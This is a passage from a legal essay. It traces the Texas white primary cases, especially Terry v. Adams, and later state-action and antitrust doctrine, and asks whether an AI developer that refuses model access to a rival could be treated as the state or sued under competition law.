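The Jaybird Democratic Association of Fort Bend County, Texas, had fewer ties to the state than the South Carolina party. It was founded in 1889, so it was not created to evade *Smith*. Every white voter on the county's official list was automatically a member, and Black voters could not join. A committee of 22, one from each voting precinct, ran a vote early in May of each election year, and the candidates paid for it. No Texas law governed any of this. The winners then entered the July Democratic primary as individuals, and the ballot did not show that the Jaybirds had endorsed them. Klarman notes that other East Texas counties had similar schemes, some dating from the late 1870s.

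The association's president, Adams, testified that its purpose was "good government" and that this had always meant excluding Black citizens. He agreed that the association voted in May because in July it would have had to let Black residents take part. He also said, correctly, that Black residents could vote for anyone they liked in July.

The turnout figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinions suggest which vote people took more seriously.

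| Year | Voters on the county list | Jaybird vote, May | Democratic primary, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 3,910 | 3,790 | 2,032 |
| 1946 | 4,460 | 3,309 | 2,996 |
| 1948 | 3,856 | 4,055 | 3,108 |

The numbers are rough, since more people voted in May 1948 than were on the list, and nobody explained why. But each year more people took part in the all-white vote than in the official primary, which was open to everyone.

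In the record, only one Jaybird winner for a county-wide office faced real opposition in the July Democratic primary. Charles Schultz won the association's endorsement for county judge in 1944 and beat his only primary opponent by 2,025 votes to 1. In 1948 the Jaybirds' limit of two consecutive terms barred him from another endorsement, so the association endorsed Baker. Schultz, the incumbent, ran in the primary anyway and lost to Baker by 2,209 to 803, getting about 27% from the same voters who had backed him four years earlier. The endorsement mattered less in precinct contests, such as those for constable and justice of the peace, where Jaybird candidates sometimes lost.

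Black voters sued in March 1950. The trial judge held that the Jaybirds were a political party and declared that the plaintiffs had a right to vote in May. He refused an injunction because the four officers the plaintiffs had sued could not control the committee of 22. The Fifth Circuit reversed his ruling, finding no state involvement that federal law could reach.

### Eight votes and three opinions

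Klarman quotes notes of the Supreme Court's private conference, in which Justice Hugo Black warned that others would copy the Jaybirds' method if the Court let it stand, and Justice Tom Clark said that approving it "would practically overturn the previous cases". Justice Robert Jackson drafted a dissent. He called the arrangement a "hateful little local scheme" and feared that striking it down would sacrifice sound principles of interpretation, but a month later he voted to strike it down.

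The Court ruled against the Jaybirds by 8 to 1 on 4 May 1953, but no opinion had five votes.

| Opinion | Justices | What counted as the state's part |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black, Douglas, Burton | Texas permitted a private copy of its election and let the official primary ratify the result |
| Frankfurter | Frankfurter alone | County election officials joined in the scheme and condoned it |
| Clark | Clark, Vinson, Reed, Jackson | Texas arranged its elections so that an organisation tied to the Democratic Party made the uncontested choice of officials |
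| Minton (dissent) | Minton alone | Nothing |

Justice Black's opinion required the least state involvement. He read the Fifteenth Amendment as covering any election that decides public issues or selects public officials. The Jaybirds used the state's voter qualifications and added a ban on Black voters, so they had produced the equivalent of an election the Constitution forbids. He wrote that the harm was then complete and that it was "immaterial" that Texas did not control the May vote. In his view, Texas violated the amendment by allowing such an election within its borders. He relied on the South Carolina cases and saw no real difference between that state's "two-step" exclusion and the "three-step" one in Fort Bend.

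Frankfurter, who found the case "by no means free of difficulty", insisted that someone holding state power had to be involved, and he found that the county's election officials were. Texas law required them to run a fair primary in July, but in May they voted alongside other white residents in a process meant to make that primary meaningless. He compared this to officials administering a fair law unfairly. He also quoted *Swift and Company v. United States* (1905), an antitrust case in which Holmes wrote that a common plan may make its separate parts unlawful.

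Frankfurter thought the wrong was what officials had done to the July primary, so he favored a different remedy. In his view, a federal court could not order the Jaybirds to admit Black voters in May, because that would make Texas responsible for running the May vote. The court should instead free the official primary from the Jaybirds' control. Justice Black's opinion affirmed the ruling that the combined process was unlawful and left the trial judge to decide what protection Black voters needed. The justices therefore did not agree on whether the plaintiffs had won the right to vote in the Jaybird election or only an end to its control over the later elections.

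Clark treated the case as an application of *Smith*. The Jaybirds were a political party, he wrote, and "part and parcel" of the Democratic Party, which Texas law regulated. A Black voter in July cast "an empty vote" after "the real decisions" had been made. Clark said that when a state sets up its elections so that a political organisation has the uncontested choice of officials, that organisation takes on attributes of government. He thought this applied whether the Jaybirds were an arm of the local party or a separate body. But these are different theories, since a separate body would have no link to Texas law through the party.

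### Minton's objection

Sherman Minton's dissent starts from facts that both sides had accepted. The Jaybirds filed nothing with the state and used no statute open to political organisations. Their winners did not have to run in the July primary, and anyone else who met the legal requirements could run too. No official had refused a qualified Black voter a ballot in July or in November. Texas had merely not forbidden the May vote, and Minton did not think that a state acts when it leaves individuals free to do what they have a right to do. If it does, the state action requirement means very little, because there is nearly always some law a state could have passed.

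Minton also denied that success makes a private group public. Candidates in parts of the country needed the approval of a church or the Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol. Unions, manufacturers, the NAACP and the Ku Klux Klan all tried to influence elections, and the courts did not ask how often each won. Minton considered the Jaybirds another pressure group holding a straw vote. He distinguished *Rice v. Elmore* on the ground that South Carolina had used the party's ballot in its general election.

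Minton answered each of his colleagues. He thought Justice Black's approach would redress a purely individual wrong, which the amendment does not reach. In his view, Frankfurter had confused officials' personal acts with their official ones, and nothing in the record showed that any official had taken part. He also thought Clark had assumed a connection to the Democratic Party without evidence. Before the decision came out, Minton had put his criticism more bluntly in a note to Jackson, quoted by Klarman: "It will be damn clear they aren't following any law."

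Minton's dissent is weakest where it compares the Jaybirds to pressure groups. A church or a union tries to persuade an electorate that includes other people, but the Jaybirds enrolled the county's entire white electorate and copied the state's election procedures. Their admitted aim was to settle the result before Black residents could vote. This shows that the May vote worked like a public election, but not what Texas did to bring it about, and Minton's objection on that point is hard to answer. Klarman thinks none of the three opinions was terribly persuasive. The justices could not state a principle that separated the Jaybirds' scheme from the discriminatory political preferences of private voters, which the First Amendment protects.

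### What follows for a private body

In *Terry v. Adams*, the Supreme Court held that the Jaybirds' scheme was unlawful, but the rule is difficult to state because the justices in the majority relied on different facts. If Fort Bend's election officials had taken no part in the Jaybirds' May primary, Justice Frankfurter would have lost his reason for voting against the Jaybirds, while the other seven justices in the majority could have written the same opinions. If the Jaybirds had also had no connection with the local Democrats, Justice Black and the two justices who joined him would still have ruled against the association. The four votes behind Justice Clark's opinion would have depended on which of his two descriptions of the association he meant.

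For a private body with no tie to government, the three opinions have different consequences:

- **Black:** the body is covered if it holds what amounts to an election for public office. He expressly left out "social or business clubs".
- **Frankfurter:** the body is not covered unless people with official duties join it in defeating those duties.
- **Clark:** the body is covered, at most, when the state's electoral system leaves it to choose public officials. He accepted that many private groups may organise to influence politics without coming under the Constitution.

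*Terry* is the closest of these cases to the AI argument, because the Jaybirds controlled the decisive stage of the election without any statute authorizing it. But all eight justices in the majority were addressing how public officials are chosen. A company that decides who may rent its chips or use its model does not choose public officials, so even Justice Black's opinion would not cover it. Later courts have also read the case narrowly.

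### Registration after 1944

The effects of these rulings on voters are easier to measure. The figures below come from Klarman, who drew on earlier histories and NAACP records. They count registered Black voters unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Place | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| South, share of eligible Black residents | 3% (1940) | 20% (1952) |
| South, number | About 200,000 (1944) | About 1 million (1952) |
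| Texas | None given | Roughly 300,000 (1948) |
| South Carolina, voters in the Democratic primary | Essentially none (1946) | About 35,000 (1948) |
| Georgia | About 20,000 (1940) | 125,000 (1947) |

The Texas number may be too high. It comes from an NAACP memorandum and would be more than half of the 540,565 adult Black citizens whom the state's lawyers had counted in 1943, far above the rate for the South as a whole. Klarman gives no Texas figure from before 1944, so the size of the increase there is unknown, but he reports that many Texas counties dropped their racial barriers at once and that Black Texans voted in large numbers in the 1946 primary. For South Carolina, South Carolina Public Radio's *"E" is for Elmore v. Rice (1947)* (2023) also gives 35,000, but as the number registered by the time of the 1948 primary.

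Klarman credits *Smith* with only part of the increase. Some of it came earlier, and lower courts had struck down white primaries in Virginia and Florida in the early 1930s with very little effect on registration. He argues that by 1944 Black Southerners were much better placed to use a favourable ruling. NAACP membership grew from roughly 50,000 in 1940 to 450,000 in 1946, which paid for lawyers and spread news of what had worked elsewhere. Veterans took their discharge papers to city hall and demanded to register. More white Southerners were willing to tolerate Black voting, and judges such as Waring extended *Smith* to cases it did not clearly cover.

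Other civil rights rulings had much less effect. A decade after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) held school segregation unconstitutional, fewer than 2% of Black children in the South attended integrated schools. Two decades after *Norris v. Alabama* (1935), which concerned the exclusion of Black jurors, almost no Black people sat on Southern criminal juries.

Klarman offers several reasons why voting was different. White Southerners cared less about keeping Black residents from the polls than about keeping schools segregated. Whites would still have a majority in every state if Black residents voted, whereas one Black juror could block a conviction. Black communities were also more united in wanting the vote than in wanting integrated schools. And a party official who turned voters away after *Smith* could be sued for damages or even prosecuted by the federal government, while plaintiffs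 in early school cases did not ask for money. These explanations are plausible, but the conditions all changed over the same few years, so we can't tell from the figures how much each one mattered.

After the primary opened to Black voters, many officials moved the exclusion to registration. In 1946, Alabama voters adopted the Boswell amendment, which required applicants to "understand and explain" a section of the US Constitution. It never mentioned race, but its supporters openly wanted registrars to use it against Black applicants. A federal court struck it down in 1949. Registrars elsewhere excluded Black applicants without a new law. Some opened their offices at times that only white residents heard about, and some asked Black applicants how many bubbles were in a bar of soap.

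The gains were mostly in towns and cities. In the rural Deep South, Black residents who tried to register risked losing their jobs or their lives, and the Justice Department investigated complaints but rarely prosecuted. In 1948 white men in Montgomery County, Georgia, murdered Isaiah Nixon for voting. Four years later, about two dozen Deep South counties still had no registered Black voters. The Supreme Court was still upholding literacy tests in 1959. Congress did not remove them until 1965, when it also allowed federal officials to replace registrars who kept discriminating.

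## Why American courts do not treat private companies as the state

After *Terry v. Adams*, people shut out by other powerful private bodies asked the courts to treat those bodies as the state too, but most lost. The white primary rulings remained good law, but judges came to treat elections as almost a special case.

### A town owned by a shipbuilder

The best precedent for applying the Constitution to a company was decided between *Smith* and *Terry*. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. It had houses, streets, sewers and a block of shops, and the company paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, tried to hand out religious literature on the sidewalk near the post office. The company required a permit and told her she would not get one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted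 her of staying on private premises after a warning.

In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 3 to reverse the trespass conviction of Grace Marsh, who had handed out religious literature in Chickasaw, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. Justice Black reasoned that a town council could not have banned religious literature from the streets, even if the residents had owned all the property themselves and set up the council. He thought a single company's ownership of the town did not justify a different result. "The more an owner, for his advantage, opens up his property" to the public, he wrote, the more the public's rights limit the owner's. He compared the town to privately owned ferries and railroads, whose owners cannot run them as freely as a farmer runs a farm.

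Justice Reed, who had written *Smith* two years earlier, dissented. He objected that Marsh could now stay on private property against the owner's will and state law simply because she wanted to spread her religious views there.

Black's sentence about open property could cover many businesses, including a company that sells model access to anyone with a credit card. The Court extended *Marsh* to a shopping centre in 1968 but gave up that extension in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976). *Marsh* now applies to little more than company towns.

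### Electricity and furniture

On 11 October 1971, the Metropolitan Edison Company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, claiming she had not paid her bills and had tampered with the meter. She sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take property without due process of law. She wanted proper notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 to 3 in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the main opinions of which are reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington.

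Justice William Rehnquist rejected each of her arguments. Even if the state had granted the company a monopoly, he did not think this settled whether the state was responsible for the disconnection. Electricity was essential, but so were the services of doctors and grocers, and that did not make their actions the state's. Pennsylvania's utility regulator had accepted a document in which the company reserved the right to disconnect customers who did not pay, but Rehnquist replied that the regulator had never considered that provision. Even approval would not be enough, he wrote, unless the state had "put its own weight" behind the practice by ordering it.

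He also stated what is now called the public-function test, under which a private body counts as the state when it exercises "powers traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". His examples were a company town, a municipal park and an election, for which he cited *Nixon v. Condon*. Pennsylvania law required utilities to supply power but put no such duty on the state, so Jackson's claim failed the test. The word "exclusively" makes the test very hard to meet, because private firms have at some time done most of what governments do.

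Justice William O. Douglas objected that Rehnquist had dismissed each fact separately instead of weighing them together. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had argued *Smith* as a lawyer, saw no value in protecting private choice when "the private company is the only electric company in town". He also warned that under the majority's reasoning a utility could refuse to serve Black customers without violating the Constitution, and Rehnquist gave no real answer to this.

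Four years later Rehnquist wrote for the majority again, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flagg Bros., Inc. v. Brooks* (1978). According to the Federalist Society, Brooks had disputed the charges for storing her furniture, and in August 1973 the warehouse company gave her ten days to settle the account before it sold the furniture. A New York statute allowed such sales, but the Court held that the state was not responsible for the sale. LexPlug's *Flagg Brothers, Inc. v. Brooks* explains that no public official took part, New York did not compel the sale, and settling a dispute over a private debt had never been a job for government alone.

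Rehnquist also used the case to limit the white primary rulings to elections that a state regulates and private elections that in practice produce the uncontested choice of public officials. His reading was close to Justice Clark's view in *Terry* and narrower than Justice Black's.

### School sports in Tennessee

The main modern case in which a private association lost concerned high school football. According to Casebriefs' *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association*, the association decided that Brentwood Academy, a private school, had broken its rule against using undue influence to recruit athletes. It put the school on probation for four years and barred its football and basketball teams from the playoffs for two.

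Brentwood won by 5 to 4 on the question of state action. As Walsh (2001) reported in Education Week, Justice David Souter wrote that the "pervasive entwinement of public institutions and public officials" outweighed the association's nominally private character. Public schools made up 84% of the association's members, their principals and other staff largely ran it, and members of the State Board of Education sat on its governing bodies. He did not need to find that regulating school sports was traditionally a task for government alone. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas complained that the Court had never before found state action based on entwinement alone.

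Brentwood still lost its case in 2007, when the Supreme Court held that the association had not violated the school's rights by enforcing its recruiting rule. The finding of state action meant only that the association had to obey the Constitution, and the Constitution allowed a government body to enforce that rule.

### Public access television and YouTube

New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels that anyone can use for free, first come, first served. New York City chose a private nonprofit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), to run the Manhattan channels. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film about what they saw as MNN's neglect of East Harlem. MNN broadcast it but later suspended both of them from its services, and they sued under the First Amendment. They had a promising case because the state had created the channels, written the access rule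 and let the city pick the operator.

In *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers sued the private operator of New York public access channels and lost 5 to 4 in the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body can become a state actor if, for example, it performs a traditional and exclusive public function, the government compels it to act, or the government acts jointly with it. The producers relied mainly on the public-function argument, which failed because private operators had run public access channels from the beginning.

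She also argued that MNN was running a public forum, a place the government has opened for speech. Kavanaugh replied that a private owner doesn't become the state by letting other people speak on its property. Goldman (2019), in *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors*, quotes his examples of grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights. The city's choice of MNN didn't make it the state either. According to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the majority compared that choice to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which turns a company into the state unless its task was already exclusively governmental.

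Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is persuasive on the facts. The city had secured the channels through its agreement with the cable company and had appointed MNN to run them under the state's rules. MNN was therefore not a private owner that had opened its own property to the public and then been regulated. She thought the majority had shown governments how to escape their constitutional duties by appointing someone else. Parker had refused to let South Carolina do something similar in *Rice v. Elmore*, but that case concerned an election.

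The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied *Halleck* to the internet the next year. Prager University, a conservative media nonprofit, had sued because YouTube marked several dozen of its videos to be hidden from users who turn on Restricted Mode. The court held that YouTube was a private forum "despite YouTube's ubiquity" (Justia, *Prager University v. Google LLC*, 2020). YouTube's importance to public debate did not make hosting other people's videos a public function.

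*The "Sovereigns of Cyberspace" and State Action* (Peters, 2017) cites earlier rulings in favor of online services, going back to 1996, when a court in Philadelphia let America Online block a company that sent bulk advertising to its subscribers.

### Private bodies with rights of their own

The Constitution may protect a private body's choice to exclude outsiders even when a legislature wants to let them in. In 1996 California voters passed Proposition 198, which gave every voter a primary ballot listing all parties' candidates and let them choose any candidate on it. Four parties sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the measure down in *California Democratic Party v. Jones* (2000), with seven justices in the majority.

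A California measure let supporters of one party help pick another's candidate. In a 1997 survey, 37% of California Republicans said they planned to vote in the Democratic primary for governor. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment protects a party's freedom to decide who belongs to it, especially when it chooses a nominee. His reasoning resembles the argument that the Texas Supreme Court accepted in *Bell v. Hill*, although by 2000 nobody could use it to defend a white primary.

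California's supporters relied on *Smith* and *Terry*, but the Court's own summary of the decision calls that reliance misplaced. Scalia read the two cases narrowly, as holding that when a state gives parties a special role in its elections, their racial discrimination becomes the state's act and violates the Fifteenth Amendment. In his view, the cases did not make everything a party does a public affair, and they stopped only exclusions that some other part of the Constitution already prohibited. No such prohibition protected a Republican who wanted to vote in a Democratic primary.

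California also made a version of the decisive-stage argument. Its supporters said that in a safe district the majority party's primary is "the determinative election", so anyone outside that party has no effective vote. Scalia answered that wanting to take part in another group's decision and being refused is not disenfranchisement. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that a primary which the state runs and pays for is a public affair, unlike a party convention. But the majority's answer is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cite the white primary cases against an AI company, because the majority accepted that a private stage might settle the result and still upheld the private body's power to exclude.

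*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gave large social media companies comparable protection. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 limiting the companies' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds and had not considered everything else the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a company such as Facebook engages in expression when it compiles a feed from other people's posts under its own rules. A state may not interfere with that selection merely to get a balance of views it prefers. EFF, a digital rights group, had made a similar argument in support of YouTube in the Prager case.

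How far this helps an AI developer is unsettled. Kagan left open the case of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered whether it would matter if a company handed its removal decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a suit against Character Technologies go ahead. The plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after using the company's chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

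A developer that refuses to sell access to a competitor is choosing its customers. That is even further from the kind of choice *Moody* protects, such as Facebook's decisions about which posts to show.

### A rival refused access to a model

Suppose a developer sells API access to its frontier model to almost anyone, but its terms exclude companies that build competing models. It cuts off one such company, which sues under the First and Fourteenth Amendments. The table shows how the cases apply to this claim.

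| Argument for treating the developer as the state | What courts have required | Why the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a public function | A task traditionally and exclusively done by government (*Jackson*) | Private companies train these models and sell access to them. Government never had the task to itself. |
| It resembles a company town | An owner who runs a whole town (*Marsh*) | The developer runs a product. Its customers still live under ordinary governments. |
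| It holds a monopoly over something essential | More than monopoly and necessity (*Jackson*) | Even a sole supplier would be in the position of Metropolitan Edison. |
| State law lets it refuse customers | Official involvement beyond permission (*Flagg Bros.*) | No official took part in the refusal. |
| It is entwined with government | Public bodies that largely make up and run it (*Brentwood*) | It has private owners and directors. |
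| Government compelled or joined the refusal | Proof of an order or joint action (*Halleck*) | The developer acted for its own commercial reasons. |

Following Douglas's objection in *Jackson*, a court could also ask whether several weak connections to the state together amount to a strong one. In this example most of those connections are absent, so considering them together would make little difference.

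Even if a court treated the developer as the state, the rival would still have to show that a government laboratory could not lawfully refuse it access. When a government treats two businesses differently, courts ordinarily require only a rational reason, and protecting a costly investment from a competitor would probably be enough. The rival would have a stronger case if the developer had cut it off for its political views, because a government usually may not punish people for their views. Black Texans excluded from the white primaries had an even stronger claim under the Fifteenth Amendment.

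Customers whom the developer refused because of their race would not need to prove state action. A federal civil rights statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Supreme Court has applied it to private parties. Congress has thus dealt with much of what worried Marshall in *Jackson* by passing a law rather than by treating companies as the state.

### Changing the facts

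A large government contract would do little to make an AI developer a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though public money covered at least 90% of its budget. A developer that sells its model to the army or a health agency is less likely than the school to count as one. The answer could change if the contract let the developer make a decision that belonged to the agency, such as which other companies could bid for public work.

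The rival has a better case, particularly against the official, if a senator or regulator privately tells the developer to drop it as a customer or face an investigation. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, made a similar claim in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). It alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

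Proving that the pressure caused the refusal is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' decisions to restrict their posts. The companies had their own policies and had begun enforcing them before most of the contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs could not show that an order against the government would help them. A rival would face much the same problem if the developer's terms already excluded competitors before officials applied pressure.

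*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this indirect method is now the main way governments restrict speech. Its examples include US pressure on credit card companies to stop processing donations to WikiLeaks. The comment warns that a court that asks only who owns the property will overlook the official behind the private company's actions. That concern is fair if the *Halleck* decision is read broadly, though *Vullo* shows that a suit against the official can still work.

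Developers can use the same protection. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Lin found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech. The next month, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

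A statute that relies on the developer's decision comes closest to the white primary. There are several versions of such a law, and they lead to different results:

- A statute confirms that developers may choose their customers. This is *Flagg Bros.*, and there is no state action.
- A regulator reviews the developer's terms and lets them stand. This is *Jackson*, and there is probably still no state action.
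- A statute forbids hospitals to buy any AI product unless a named developer has approved it. The developer's refusal now has the force of law, as the Texas executive committee's resolution did in *Condon*.

In the hospital example, the rival could also challenge the statute itself. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners fix terms for everyone else in the industry, partly because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. The state-action claim could still fail. Courts have usually declined to treat FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, as a state actor, even though federal law in effect makes most brokers join it. But the rival could at least point to a government decision, which it cannot do when a developer simply enforces its own terms.

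### Proposals to widen the law

Some scholars think the doctrine draws the line between private and state action in the wrong place. Peters agrees that, under current doctrine, the First Amendment does not apply to companies such as Facebook. He proposes that judges balance owners' rights against users' rights, and that they be able to call a space public even if it does not fit the traditional definition. This would revive much of Black's reasoning in *Marsh*. Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the related criticism that the Court put property ahead of speech in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*.

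In *Public Law, Private Platforms*, Woods (2023) looks beyond speech and argues that large platforms have turned small exceptions in the law into ordinary practice. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels from discriminating by race but exempts people who rent out a few rooms in their own home. That exemption covered a small part of the market until Airbnb brought many such hosts together. Woods wants courts to expand existing doctrines that limit private conduct with public effects, including the public-function test and the rule against enforcing contracts that violate public policy. He considers antitrust "beside the point" for this problem.

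Peters is concerned with users who want to speak, and Woods with public laws that platforms let people avoid. Neither proposal was designed for a company that wants to buy from its competitor. An AI company that loses access to a model suffers mainly commercial harm, so competition law is much more relevant than Woods's remark suggests.

Widening the state action doctrine would also have drawbacks. In *Halleck*, Kavanaugh defended the doctrine's current limits as protecting "a robust sphere of individual liberty". If every business open to the public had to follow the First Amendment, a forum for cancer patients could not remove people who wanted to argue about elections. A balancing test might avoid that result, but companies would often have to go to court to find out which rules they could enforce.

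Justice Thomas suggested another approach in 2021, in a case about President Trump blocking critics on Twitter. The Court threw out the lower court's ruling because Trump had left office. Thomas wrote separately that part of the answer to concentrated private control might lie in "doctrines that limit the right of a private company to exclude". One was common carrier law, which requires businesses such as railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* points out that he was mostly describing what a legislature might do, not arguing that platforms were already common carriers or, in general, state actors.

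*Justice Thomas's Misguided Concurrence on Platform Regulation* (Szóka and Barthold, 2021) says the argument for treating social media platforms as common carriers is weak. A common reply is that a telephone company carries any conversation, while social media companies have always told users what they will not host. Thomas raised the idea again in *Moody*, but AEI notes that Kagan's majority opinion never refers to common carriers. Volokh (2021) finds the argument stronger for hosting, where a company stores what a user posts, than for recommending, where it chooses what to promote.

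Common-carrier duties would suit the refused rival better than state action does. They would bind the developer directly, so the rival would not have to show that a government official was behind the refusal. A legislature could also specify which refusals are allowed, such as refusing a customer who has not paid or has used the model to build a weapon. The law would still face a free-speech objection. A model generates its own answers, so a developer has a better claim to be speaking than a telephone company does. That claim would be strongest against a law dictating what the model must say, and much weaker against one that only barred the developer from turning away competitors.

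## How competition law has dealt with private gatekeeping rules

A company that an AI developer has turned away can sue under competition law without showing that government took part in the refusal. Competition law may also help explain the white primary rulings. In "Politics as Markets" (1998), the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes argued, using the white primary as one example, that judges should look at election rules much as antitrust authorities look at markets.

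### Elections as markets

Issacharoff and Pildes worried about political lock-ups, which are rules that make the people in power immune from challenge. The term comes from company takeovers, in which a target's managers sometimes make a deal with one bidder that leaves the others little chance. Issacharoff (2000), in *Oversight of Regulated Political Markets*, compared political lock-ups to monopoly power because both create a barrier that rivals can't overcome by competing harder. Since the politicians who could repeal such a rule benefit from it, he thought the pressure to change it had to come from outside, which in practice meant the courts.

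On this view, judges should pay less attention to individual rights and more to "the background markets in partisan control", a phrase that Yen-tu Su quotes in an essay for the article's 25th anniversary. Issacharoff and Pildes revisit the argument in *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024). They explain that open competition would let a cohesive minority seek advantage for itself, so courts would face fewer hard decisions about which policies it was owed. In the hypothetical county described earlier, an open primary would have given both candidates a reason to seek Black votes.

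The 1923 Texas statute also worked a bit like the rules of a cartel. It applied to every Democratic primary in the state, so a county party could not admit Black voters to its primary even if it wanted their votes.

Katz (2004), in *Resurrecting the White Primary*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on antitrust law. She argues that the core holding of the white primary cases was that all voters must have access to the "sole juncture of meaningful electoral decision making", which is the decisive-stage idea stated as a constitutional rule. She also thinks the Supreme Court has since repudiated that holding, in decisions such as *California Democratic Party v. Jones*.

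Schleicher (2004), in *"Politics as Markets" Reconsidered*, accepts the comparison between elections and markets but thinks Issacharoff and Pildes used the wrong economics. Where the candidate with the most votes takes the only seat, voters don't want to waste a vote on a third party, so two parties tend to dominate. He compares this to a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Economists usually advise regulators to tolerate such a firm, stop it from abusing its position and open neighboring markets to competition. For elections, that would mean accepting the two big parties but making it easy for candidates to get onto their primary ballots. In one-party Texas this reasoning would arguably have supported *Smith* anyway, since competition was possible only inside the party that was going to win.

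Cain, in *Party Autonomy and Two-Party Electoral Competition*, questions whether more choice improves democracy. In 1998, the only time California used the primary system that the Court struck down in *Jones*, turnout was 29.8% of those eligible, compared with an average of 27.4% in the three previous comparable primaries. Independents, whom the old rules had shut out, could account for the whole increase. Ming-Sung Kuo worries more about judges acting as legislators, as he says Germany's constitutional court effectively did when it cut the vote share that a new party needed for public funding from 2% to 0.5%.

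These objections are weaker in commercial markets, where the law already aims to protect competition and judges have over a century of cases to work from. A bigger problem for the AI comparison is that Black Texans were voters, who correspond to customers in a market, while a company that loses access to a model is usually a would-be competitor. Antitrust law protects competitors only to the extent that harming them also harms competition.

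### A law aimed at private conduct

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to break up the trusts that controlled industries such as oil and sugar. Section 1 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and Section 2 bans monopolising a market or attempting to. Neither section requires government involvement. The later Clayton Act lets a business harmed by a violation sue for three times its loss.

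Taken literally, Section 1 would ban much ordinary business. *Voter Welfare* (Issacharoff, 2016) points out that someone who agrees to sell a car in six months at a fixed price has restrained trade in that car. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat some practices, such as price-fixing, as unlawful *per se*, so the plaintiff must prove only that the practice took place. They judge most others under the rule of reason, in which a judge or jury weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

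In antitrust cases, state action can help the defendant. The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. A gatekeeper facing an antitrust claim may therefore want to attribute its rules to the state, even though doing so would weaken its defense against a constitutional claim.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when separate parties have agreed on something. Section 2 can reach a company acting alone, but only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. The law is stricter about joint exclusion because a company that one supplier turns away can try another, unless the suppliers have agreed to turn it away together. A court can also open a joint arrangement to outsiders more easily. The members already share something with each other, so the court can look at the terms they give themselves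 instead of inventing a price.

### Rivals who own the entrance

In the early twentieth century, twenty-four railway lines met at St. Louis, but none ran through it because a bridge over the Mississippi cost too much for each railroad to build its own. For a time, a ferry company and two bridges, each with its own connecting tracks, competed for traffic across the river. Congress had barred the owners of other bridges from buying shares in the newer one, but it later dropped the ban. A company set up by the financier Jay Gould and a group of railroads then acquired all three systems. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned the company, and another could become an owner only if all of them agreed.

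In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a combination controlling the tracks to two bridges was unlawful. Justice Horace Lurton wrote that "none could enter, though the gate stood open", without complying with the owners' terms. A court that looked only at the bridges would have found nothing wrong, because they were open to every railroad on equal terms. Black Texans faced much the same problem when they could vote in November elections but not in the white primaries that preceded them.

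The owners said other railroads could use the terminals at the same charges they paid themselves. Lurton accepted this but found nothing in the contracts that gave outsiders a right to it. He kept the company whole because a single terminal system was useful to the city, but he required the owners to rewrite their contracts to give outsiders equal use. The Court would split up the system only if they failed. He also relied heavily on the geography of St. Louis, so the ruling does not condemn every terminal that competitors own together.

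A harder case came in 1945, because the excluded companies could get news elsewhere. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news, and its bylaws forbade them to supply that news to outsiders. The bylaws named no newspaper, and one that competed with no member could join fairly easily. But if a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay a tenth of all the assessments that members in its part of the local market had paid since 1900. In New York, that came to more than $1 million.

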